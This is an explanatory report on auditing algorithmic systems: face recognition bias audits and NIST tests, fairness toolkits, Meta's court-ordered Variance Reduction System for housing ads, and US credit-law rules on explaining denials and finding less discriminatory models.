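*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reran the benchmark in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named. Subtracting these two figures from each company's 2017 rate gives upper and lower limits for its 2018 rate.

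| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | At most 3.1% | Down at least 17.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% to 16.8% | Down 17.7 to 30.4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 4.3% to 17.0% | Down 17.7 to 30.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

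The products clearly improved on this benchmark, but it is less certain that publicity was the cause, mainly because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by about 19 points without any publicity, more than at least one named company achieved. If the rate had been 31%, it would not have improved. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random, and five companies are too few for a reliable comparison.

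The named companies may also have tuned their products to the benchmark, which the researchers had offered for download. A retest on the same 1,270 people cannot rule this out. There is some evidence that Microsoft made a real improvement. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the company improved its results by balancing its training data.

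Still, all three companies updated their products within months, and accuracy improved most for the group on which the audit had found the most errors. Publicity likely played some part, so audit tools probably have some value even without a law.

### Face recognition errors in the latest government tests

These results are now dated, and they concern gender classification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software on large collections of photographs that it keeps private. Vendors take part voluntarily. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. In a police database search, a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

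In 2019 NIST reported that, in many but not all of the algorithms it tested, false positives varied much more between demographic groups than false negatives. In the same report, NIST urged caution in drawing conclusions from earlier studies such as Buolamwini's, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*.

Large differences between demographic groups remain. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results from March 2025, uses a threshold for each algorithm that produces 3 false positives per 100,000 comparisons overall. The Federation of American Scientists analysed these results and found that the best-performing algorithm wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, but only one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was on average 23 times higher for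 West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from June 2026, gives NIST figures for one algorithm's comparisons of men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm produced about one false positive in 24,000 comparisons between Eastern Europeans and one in 1,550 between West Africans.

Some of these ratios may be too high. Estimates for narrow groups are noisy, cameras and lighting differ between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false positive. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5 in practice. He gave this figure in a private conversation, though, and has a commercial interest in a low one.

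Face recognition has become much more accurate for everyone, but not necessarily more equal. If error rates of 4% and 2% both halve, the gap shrinks from two percentage points to one, but the first group still suffers twice as many errors. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of products from eight companies. Some had reduced the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years, while others had not, and at some it had grown. The chief scientist also said that NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce such differences, so a voluntary public test can have some effect on the vendors that enter it.

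### What fairness toolkits leave out

A fairness toolkit is software that measures differences between groups in a model's results. The user typically supplies the model's decisions, the correct answers and each person's group, and the toolkit calculates quantities such as impact ratios and error rates. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn are two of the best-known open-source toolkits.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360. Only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit, so most had help with particular calculations but had to work out the rest of the process themselves.

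For their own study, Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who conducted audits or built tools for them. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, government agencies and newsrooms. The catalogue covers far more than fairness toolkits, because the researchers counted any software, service or document that people use in an audit, and sorted them by seven stages of the process. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for three other tasks:

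- **Discovering harms.** Before measuring anything, an auditor has to decide which system to examine and what might be wrong with it. Only 45 of the tools served this stage, among them the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.
- **Communicating results.** The people who could act on a finding have to learn of it and understand it.
- **Securing a response.** Someone has to press for a change after the audit, which the researchers call advocacy.

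Practitioners often adapted existing tools or wrote their own. They also had trouble finding suitable tools, applying consistent standards and obtaining good data that nobody had tampered with. Better evaluation software would not get outside auditors that data, because the company being audited usually holds it.

The follow-up, *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025), raises the count to over 400 tools and reaches the same conclusion. It also draws on 35 interviews, apparently the same ones, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds evidence that many evaluation tools work in only one language. Tests in six languages found large weaknesses in language models' performance across languages, which an English-only audit would miss.

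The studies are good evidence of what auditors lack, but neither measured whether AI systems improved after someone used a toolkit. A company might find a gap with Fairlearn and correct it without telling anyone, and no catalogue of tools would record this. The interviewees also came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and most were in North America.

*Gender Shades* did the work that most toolkits leave to their users. It chose a fault to look for, collected the data, named the companies and published a result that a journalist could explain in one sentence. Buolamwini later helped check whether the products had changed. A company that runs a toolkit on its own model might find an equally large gap, but it can keep the result private.

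### What took the place of law

Publicity probably influenced these companies through their customers and their reputations, although Raji and Buolamwini did not measure the two effects separately. The companies sold their software to other businesses, which could now compare three suppliers on the same test and switch to a better one. Microsoft and IBM were also well known, and bad publicity could damage their reputations.

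The companies sold a service that anyone could query, so the auditors could test it easily and without permission. The companies also had a commercial reason to correct the gap, because they could then sell a more accurate product. Between the two tests, the named companies' error rates over all faces fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Other corrections cost money. An advertising platform, for example, might lose revenue if it changed how it chooses the audience for an advert.

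Publicity can also lead to a dispute that nobody has the authority to settle. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, and reported that it had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with other people's mugshots. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, Amazon objected that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80% instead of the 99% its documentation recommended for police work. It added that the racial pattern in the errors might reflect the photographs in the database. The ACLU replied that an inaccurate default was itself dangerous. Both had a point, but no official standard specified which threshold a fair test should use.

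A company's fame does little to protect people when outsiders cannot examine its system. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff followed, confronted or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl, because of false matches. Shoppers could not query the software or count its errors, and Rite Aid had not tested its accuracy. After years of harm, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, relied on general consumer protection law to ban the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

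Market pressure is even weaker when a vendor has no public brand and sells to organisations that are little affected by its errors. A police force that buys poor software may waste some time on false leads, but the people it wrongly arrests suffer most of the harm and cannot switch to another supplier. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, mostly of black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. Careless police work contributed to many of these arrests, so more accurate software would not have prevented all of them.

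Governments could create some of the missing demand through their own purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests purchasing rules that would require vendors to enter public evaluations and publish the results. Such rules could cover software for police forces, but they would not apply to software bought by a pharmacy chain.

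## Meta's advertising settlement and the tool it required

In June 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US government to build software that would show housing adverts to a more representative audience. The software did not exist when Meta signed. Outside researchers had already measured the problem, as others had with face analysis, but in this case the government could go beyond publicising it by demanding a correction, negotiating numerical targets and requiring regular checks.

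### Why an advert aimed at everyone can reach a skewed audience

A Facebook advertiser chooses who may see an advert, and Facebook's delivery algorithm selects which of those people are shown it. Early criticism concerned the advertiser's choice. In 2016 journalists placed housing adverts that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", and Facebook later removed many of the options that made this possible, but this did not change how the algorithm delivered adverts. Some advertisers who spoke to ProPublica were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

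Whenever a user's screen has room for an advert, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's value in the auction:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a given user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a landlord's bid is 10, the advert's quality score is 0.05, and the best rival advert has a total value of 0.20. If a user's predicted click rate is 2%, the landlord's advert has a total value of 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 and wins. If the rate is 1%, the total value is 0.15 and the advert loses. If most white users in the audience resemble the first user and most black users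 resemble the second, the advert will go mainly to white users, even though the landlord targeted both groups and the predictions differ by only one percentage point. This can happen without data on anyone's race, because the algorithm can learn from past behaviour that correlates with race.

### Two audits by paying customers

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) studied delivery separately from targeting by comparing Facebook adverts that had the same target audience but different content or budgets. The researchers ran hundreds of adverts, spending over $8,500. In the most extreme cases, their adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% black. The audiences for their housing adverts ranged from about 51%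 to 72% black.

Even when the adverts were identical, the budget affected who saw them. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, presumably because other advertisers bid more for women and low-budget campaigns lost those auctions.

Users might have caused the differences in delivery by clicking on some adverts and ignoring others. Ali and colleagues therefore made images that were over 98% transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but still contained the original image data. Facebook delivered them differently depending on whether the hidden picture was stereotypically male or female. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested. Although the researchers had only black-box access, they learned something about the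 cause of the skew as well as its size.

A platform could still defend a skewed job advert. US employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, and if more men than women in the audience have them, an algorithm that looks for qualified people will favour men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) accounted for this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications but had different shares of men and women in their existing workforces. One pair was delivery jobs at Domino's, a pizza chain whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, a grocery service whose drivers are mostly women.

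The two adverts ran at the same time and targeted the same people. The number of women online, the competition from other advertisers and the pool of qualified people were therefore the same for both. If the Domino's advert reached a higher proportion of men than the Instacart advert, qualifications could not explain it. The researchers found a statistically significant gender skew of this kind on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, though LinkedIn's delivery may still have been skewed. It is also unclear whether the employment law applies to advertising platforms.

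### From a charge to a settlement

The legal case began before either audit appeared. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and issued a formal charge on 28 March 2019. The case relied on the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits housing discrimination on seven grounds, including race, sex, religion and disability. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads*, HUD claimed that Facebook's targeting mechanisms worked "just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by protected class. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues' audit, published in April 2019, provided such evidence. It is unclear how much the government relied on the audit, but Facebook's reply was much harder to defend afterwards.

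Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge, and the two sides then negotiated for years. The Justice Department filed its complaint and the settlement together on 21 June 2022, and a judge approved the settlement six days later. It was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta denied any wrongdoing and the court made no finding of liability, so the case leaves open whether a skewed delivery algorithm violates the Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time, but this was trivial for a company of its size and mattered far less than the settlement's other obligations.

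The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to withdraw "Special Ad Audience" from housing adverts. This tool found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook had created it by modifying an older tool under a 2019 settlement with a civil-rights group, but outside auditors found that the modified version still produced biased audiences.

Meta also had to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the audience that saw a housing advert more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it. The agreement specified the system's purpose but not how well it had to work. Meta and the department had until 16 December 2022 to try to agree on targets. Without a deal, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and the government could resume its case, which gave Meta a strong reason to build something that worked. The two sides met every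 month to discuss Meta's tests, so the negotiators knew how well the system performed when they chose the targets. The targets therefore probably reflect what Meta could achieve at the time more than any independent view of what a fair audience is.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe the system they built at Meta. One of them, Miranda Bogen, had also worked on the 2019 audit. The system's baseline is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many adverts they saw, so someone who saw 300 counts three times as much as someone who saw 100.

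Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta has no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method also common in checks on lenders. For each racial group, BISG multiplies two census statistics: the share of people with the user's surname who belong to the group, and the share of the group who live in the user's area. It then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

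Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are black, and that one of them lives in a ZIP code with 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 10,000 of its black people. Multiplying the figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for black, so the probability that this person is black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2 = 73%. Meta assigns people to a group if the probability exceeds 50%, so it counts this person as black, with a 27% chance of being wrong. A higher threshold would produce fewer mistakes but leave more people without an estimate. New York City forbids its bias auditors to use inferred data like this, but Meta's settlement could hardly have worked without it.

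To protect privacy, Meta counts impressions (showings of an advert) in batches and adds random noise to each group's count. This technique, differential privacy, makes it difficult to work out anyone's estimated race from a change in the totals.

The system then calculates a gap, which Meta calls the variance. It takes the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the advert's impressions, ignores the minus signs, adds the differences up and halves the total. The result is the smallest share of impressions that would have to go to other groups for the two distributions to match. In the following example, which leaves out the noise, the system begins to influence delivery after 300 impressions.

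| Group | Eligible audience | First 300 impressions | Next 700 impressions | All 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 8% | 19.4% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 14% | 19.7% | 18% |
| White | 50% | 66% | 50.3% | 55% |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 10.6% | 11% |
| Gap | | 18% | 0.9% | 6% |

The first gap is ½ × (12 + 6 + 16 + 2) = 18%, so 54 of the first 300 impressions would have to go to other groups. Delivery is almost perfect after that, but the final gap is still 6% because the early impressions count toward it.

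Meta closes the gap by changing bids. When a housing advert competes for a user, a machine-learning model receives the latest noisy measurement for that advert and a numerical summary of the user's behaviour that excludes race and sex. In training, the model was rewarded when a raised bid brought impressions to groups that had received too few, and penalised when it brought them to groups that had received too many. One model covers sex and another covers race, and the system raises the bid only when both models' outputs support doing so. In the landlord's auction, multiplying the bid by 1.6 would raise the advert's value for the second user from 0.15 to 0.21, just enough to beat the rival. The system can also lower bids for users in groups that have seen the advert too often.

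*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if the VRS succeeds, the result is the same as using demographic attributes directly. The indirect method's main advantage is therefore privacy, because the bidding model never receives an individual's estimated race.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the system on live adverts for two weeks. The share of housing adverts with a gap above 10% was 76% lower for sex and 54% lower for race than among adverts without the VRS. For example, if 40 in every 100 adverts exceeded the threshold for race without the VRS, about 18 would exceed it with the VRS. A version that could raise bids but not lower them reduced the share by only 54% for sex and 30% for race.

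### The targets and the reviewer

The Justice Department and Meta set targets, rising in stages, for "coverage", the percentage of housing adverts whose gap does not exceed a threshold. The first results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and the later ones from its 2024 report of the same title. All figures in this table are for adverts with at least 300 impressions.

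| Gap | Target, early 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Adverts with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly higher targets, which Meta also met. The final targets still allowed almost a fifth of housing adverts to have a racial gap above 10%, and set no limit on how large those gaps could be.

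The independent reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. Each time, Guidehouse recalculated the coverage from Meta's data and matched Meta's figures exactly. This is good evidence that Meta calculated correctly, but Guidehouse had only totals for each advert and could not trace them back to individual users. Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's process to look for errors.

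In that test, the privacy noise raised the average racial gap in the invented data from 5.0% to 6.7% in 2023. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, the measured gap for one advert ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average the noise made Meta look worse, lowering coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. It also makes individual results hard for an outsider to dispute, because Meta could attribute any discrepancy to noise. The compliance agreement defines the noise settings, according to Guidehouse, but Meta's public description of the system omits them.

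In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse ran no test adverts and therefore had little means of checking Meta's counts. Guidehouse also received no information about costs. The settlement entitled Guidehouse to whatever it needed to verify the targets, and a court could resolve disputes over access. But the targets concerned only the gap, so Guidehouse would have struggled to justify asking for anything else.

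### What the targets left out

The VRS covered sex and race but none of the other grounds in the Fair Housing Act, such as religion or disability. It also counted impressions and not people. If an advert reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the impressions, although far more men have seen it. Upturn's *VRS Explainer* (2025) makes the same criticism. (Upturn is a US civil-rights organisation that also took part in the 2019 audit.)

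An advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets on small adverts and leave the largest ones skewed. Using data on over 32,000 political adverts on Meta's platforms, Imana and colleagues calculated that if the 19% of adverts allowed to exceed the 10% threshold for race were the largest ones, they would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and housing adverts may vary less in size. Guidehouse could check for this, because it already receives the number of impressions for each advert.

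Imana and colleagues tested the system itself by running 36 pairs of identical adverts. They labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switched on the VRS, and left the other unlabelled. The adverts were actually for products and services such as hair products, golf and university courses, because Meta can reject housing adverts that lack the label. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20.

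Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so the researchers used location as a substitute for race, though in a different way from BISG. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they uploaded lists of only black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others. They could then tell the race of the people who saw the advert from Meta's report of where they saw it.

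In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial gap exceeded 10% without the VRS and was below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5%. The gender gap was mostly below 5% even without the VRS. The method partly explains the small gaps with the VRS, because the researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average of those adverts. But their separate estimate of the audience's racial make-up was almost identical to that baseline, so the improvement is probably real.

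Alongside this improvement, adverts with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. For the hair product, both groups the researchers compared saw less of the advert in four of six tests. The settlement did not prevent Meta from closing a gap this way, by showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

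These drawbacks may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 budget into four equal parts and ran separate campaigns for black men, black women, white men and white women. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe protected groups, so they could not do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them with its own estimates. The tests were small and used no real housing adverts, so they show that a better method may exist but not how it would perform across the whole platform.

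The settlement did not cover job or credit adverts. In July 2023 Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to go beyond the settlement, and the company later voluntarily extended the VRS to both types of advert. Imana and colleagues tested the extension with the hair-product advert. Without the VRS, 60% to 65% of its impressions went to black users. The share fell to 43% or 44%, close to the baseline, when the advert was labelled as a housing advert, but only to between 55% and 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert. The test used a single advert with three repetitions, but the VRS worked much better where Meta had a legal target to meet, even though the company and the underlying system were the same.

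### Whether oversight ended in 2026

Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is unclear from the public record whether it ended then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, listed the case as ongoing in December 2025.

Public reporting seems to have stopped much earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024. Guidehouse should have completed about three more reports by January 2026, but the Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* had by then not changed for a year. The settlement requires a report every four months but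 does not require anyone to publish it, so Guidehouse may have continued its work.

Meta has to run the VRS only until the settlement expires. If it expired on schedule, Meta is now free to change the system, relax its targets or switch it off, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. It is unclear whether Meta has done any of these. An outside researcher could test whether the system still works by repeating the paired adverts, at $20 each.

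In August 2026, Meta accepted broader scrutiny when it settled claims by state governments over teenagers' use of social media. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor would have access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, and that the public would receive summaries of the findings. Most of those obligations would last ten years, compared with four for the VRS.

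## US credit law: explaining denials and searching for fairer models

A US lender that rejects an application must give the applicant specific reasons, even if a model with a thousand inputs made the decision. Comparing outcomes between groups was enough for the hiring and advertising audits, but it cannot explain why one person was turned down, so a lender with a complex model needs some form of interpretability. Until July 2026, federal rules also gave lenders an incentive to look for models with smaller gaps in outcomes between groups. The government then removed that incentive but kept the requirement to explain denials.

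### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has been responsible for it since 2011.

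Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, it cannot simply cite its internal standards or a score that was too low. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear.

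The notice can still be brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how much this mattered. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

Lenders that use complex models must still explain their denials. In its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report on its examinations of lenders, the CFPB accepted that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations but insisted that they must be able to validate the accuracy of these methods. A lender can avoid needing such methods by choosing a simpler model, such as a scorecard that adds up points for income, debts and payment history, because the reasons for a denial can be read directly from the points. Lenders need interpretability tools to meet the duty only when they choose a model that nobody can read in this way, usually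 because it predicts defaults better.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Shapley values are a common way to get reasons from a complex model. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularised them in machine learning through the SHAP method. In lending, the players are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a baseline group.

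The calculation starts with people from the baseline group and replaces their values with the applicant's, one input at a time. An input's contribution is the change in the average score when its turn comes. This change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

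The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the baseline group. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

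Suppose a model deducts 60 points from applicants with both a short credit history and heavy credit use, but nothing from those with only one of these, and that the baseline applicant has neither. Switching the baseline's history to a short one first leaves the score unchanged, and switching to heavy credit use then lowers it by 60. In the reverse order, the switch in history lowers it by 60. Averaging the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of −30. But an applicant with both problems could recover all 60 points by fixing either one, so a Shapley value does not measure how much an applicant would gain from a change.

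With 1,000 inputs there are about 10^301 sets to average over, so software samples some of them or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline group can change which reason comes out on top. Take a lender that scores applicants as 0.5 × months of credit history − 2 × percentage of available credit in use, and approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant with 20 months of history who uses 60% of her credit scores 10 − 120 = −110. Her contributions depend on whom the lender compares her with:

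| Baseline group | Average history | Average credit use | Contribution of history | Contribution of credit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 120 months | 40% | −50 | −40 |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 100 months | 24% | −40 | −72 |
| All approved applicants | 140 months | 25% | −60 | −70 |

Her main problem is her short credit history when she is compared with all applicants (0.5 × (20 − 120) = −50), but it is her credit use when she is compared with people who only just qualified (−2 × (60 − 24) = −72).

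The commentary to Regulation B limits the choice of baseline but accepts both of these. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those "at or slightly above" the minimum passing score. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The average approved applicant, a natural choice for a programmer, is not a listed baseline. In this case, though, it puts the reasons in the same order as the group just above the minimum score.

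In this example, the lender would probably list both reasons with either baseline. The choice matters more when a model has hundreds of inputs and the notice has room for only about four reasons. An applicant who wants to qualify next time would usually learn more from a comparison with people who barely passed, because it shows what separates her from them. But a lender can legally choose the other baseline, even if its motive is to give less awkward reasons.

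For a scorecard that adds up points, the commentary's method gives the same answer as a Shapley value with the same baseline group. In a complex model, the points for one factor depend on the other factors, so there is no average score for each factor to compare with. Shapley values extend the method to such models, but the lender has to make further choices to use them.

One choice is how to treat inputs that move together. Suppose a model takes 80 points off the applicant's score for credit use and ignores her total card balance, although the two always rise and fall together. If the software replaces each input separately, it assigns all 80 points to credit use. If it instead fills in missing values with likely ones based on the known values, it can infer credit use from the card balance, so it assigns 40 of the lost points to each input. Replacing inputs separately suits Regulation B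 better, because the commentary allows only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. But it also tests the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a very large balance with almost no credit use, and the model may behave erratically there.

Lenders also have to condense many inputs into a few phrases. If ten measures of card debt each lower an applicant's score by 6 points and a recent missed payment lowers it by 20, the missed payment has the largest effect of any single input. If the lender groups the ten measures under "credit use", they lower the score by 60 points together and come first. The commentary has no rule for this grouping.

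### How reliable the reasons are

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same decision. The practitioners they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the results, but a lender has to send the applicant one list of reasons. Disagreement does not prove that a method is wrong, since two methods may answer slightly different questions, just as two baselines do.

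FinRegLab, a US research organisation, ran tests closer to lenders' needs with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University, and published them in 2022 as *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They applied open-source tools and several companies' products to credit models of varying complexity. In one test, they changed the inputs that a tool had named to see whether the model's prediction changed. Some tools identified important inputs reliably even in complex models, but no tool was best at every task. The results are four years old and do not show how today's products perform. They suggest, however, that a lender can meet the duty to explain with a complex model, provided it tests its explanation tool on that model.

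By January 2025, CFPB examiners had found that some car-loan companies, whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables, had not validated their methods for selecting the reasons they gave for denials. After the examiners told them to do so, the companies changed their procedures and sent in reports on their validation work, which the CFPB was still reviewing when it published its findings. The CFPB did not report how many applicants had received wrong reasons. Most of the reasons may have been right, but the companies had no evidence either way.

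Since companies can also manipulate explanations, an examiner needs to be able to test the model as well as read the notices.

### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Regulation B long covered disparate impact as well. Under that doctrine, a lender breaks the law if a neutral policy hurts a protected group and either lacks a legitimate justification or has a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose. For a credit model, the alternative is usually another model.

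Such alternatives can exist because two models may make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 from group A and 600 from group B would repay it. Two models each approve 1,200 people.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1,700 of 2,000 | 1,700 of 2,000 |
| Approved applicants who would default | 50 | 50 |
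| Approved from group A | 760 | 700 |
| Approved from group B | 440 | 500 |
| Creditworthy applicants rejected from group A | 65 | 125 |
| Creditworthy applicants rejected from group B | 185 | 125 |
| Impact ratio for group B | 0.58 | 0.71 |

A lender that considers only accuracy and loan defaults has no reason to prefer either model. It may never find Model 2, because it can stop looking once it has one model that predicts well. Both models would fail the four-fifths rule, but Model 2 spreads the mistaken rejections equally.

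Software looks for alternatives by training many models. A simple approach is to remove or replace one input at a time and train the model again. More recent methods include the gap between groups in the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total = prediction error + λ × gap

The number λ sets how heavily the gap counts. Suppose the software can produce a model with an error of 0.100 and a gap of 0.12, one with an error of 0.101 and a gap of 0.08, or one with an error of 0.110 and a gap of 0.03. When λ is zero, the software selects the most accurate model. Once λ exceeds 0.025, it selects the second model, which has 0.001 more error but a smaller gap. Once λ exceeds 0.18, it selects the model with the smallest gap. The lender can train models with many values of λ and choose among them.

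The software needs each person's actual or estimated group during training. Lenders commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Meta does. The finished model does not need group data to score an applicant. In the tests by FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers, these automated methods reduced gaps more than removing inputs did, for the same loss of accuracy.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model that looks fairer on past applications may not remain so on future ones. They also show that an alternative model can meet the lender's business needs yet leave consumers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group, if the definition of an alternative ignores consumers' welfare. A lender therefore needs to test a candidate model on data not used in the search, and to look at more than the size of the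 gap between groups.

### What the bureau's examiners found

The bureau's examiners carried out such searches themselves. At credit card lenders, they found worse outcomes for black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and pricing, and their analysis suggested that how the lenders built or used their models contributed to some of the gaps. They then used open-source debiasing methods to generate alternative models, keeping the lenders' credit strategy and type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a potential alternative that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original.

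The lenders could have used similar, freely available methods before the examiners arrived, but according to the CFPB, their own searches for alternative models had been inadequate. The examiners directed them to document the business need for each model, search for alternatives, measure how each alternative affected accuracy, and record why they had chosen a particular model. The lenders began to develop a process for this. The open-source tools became much more useful once someone had both access to the models and the authority to demand a response.

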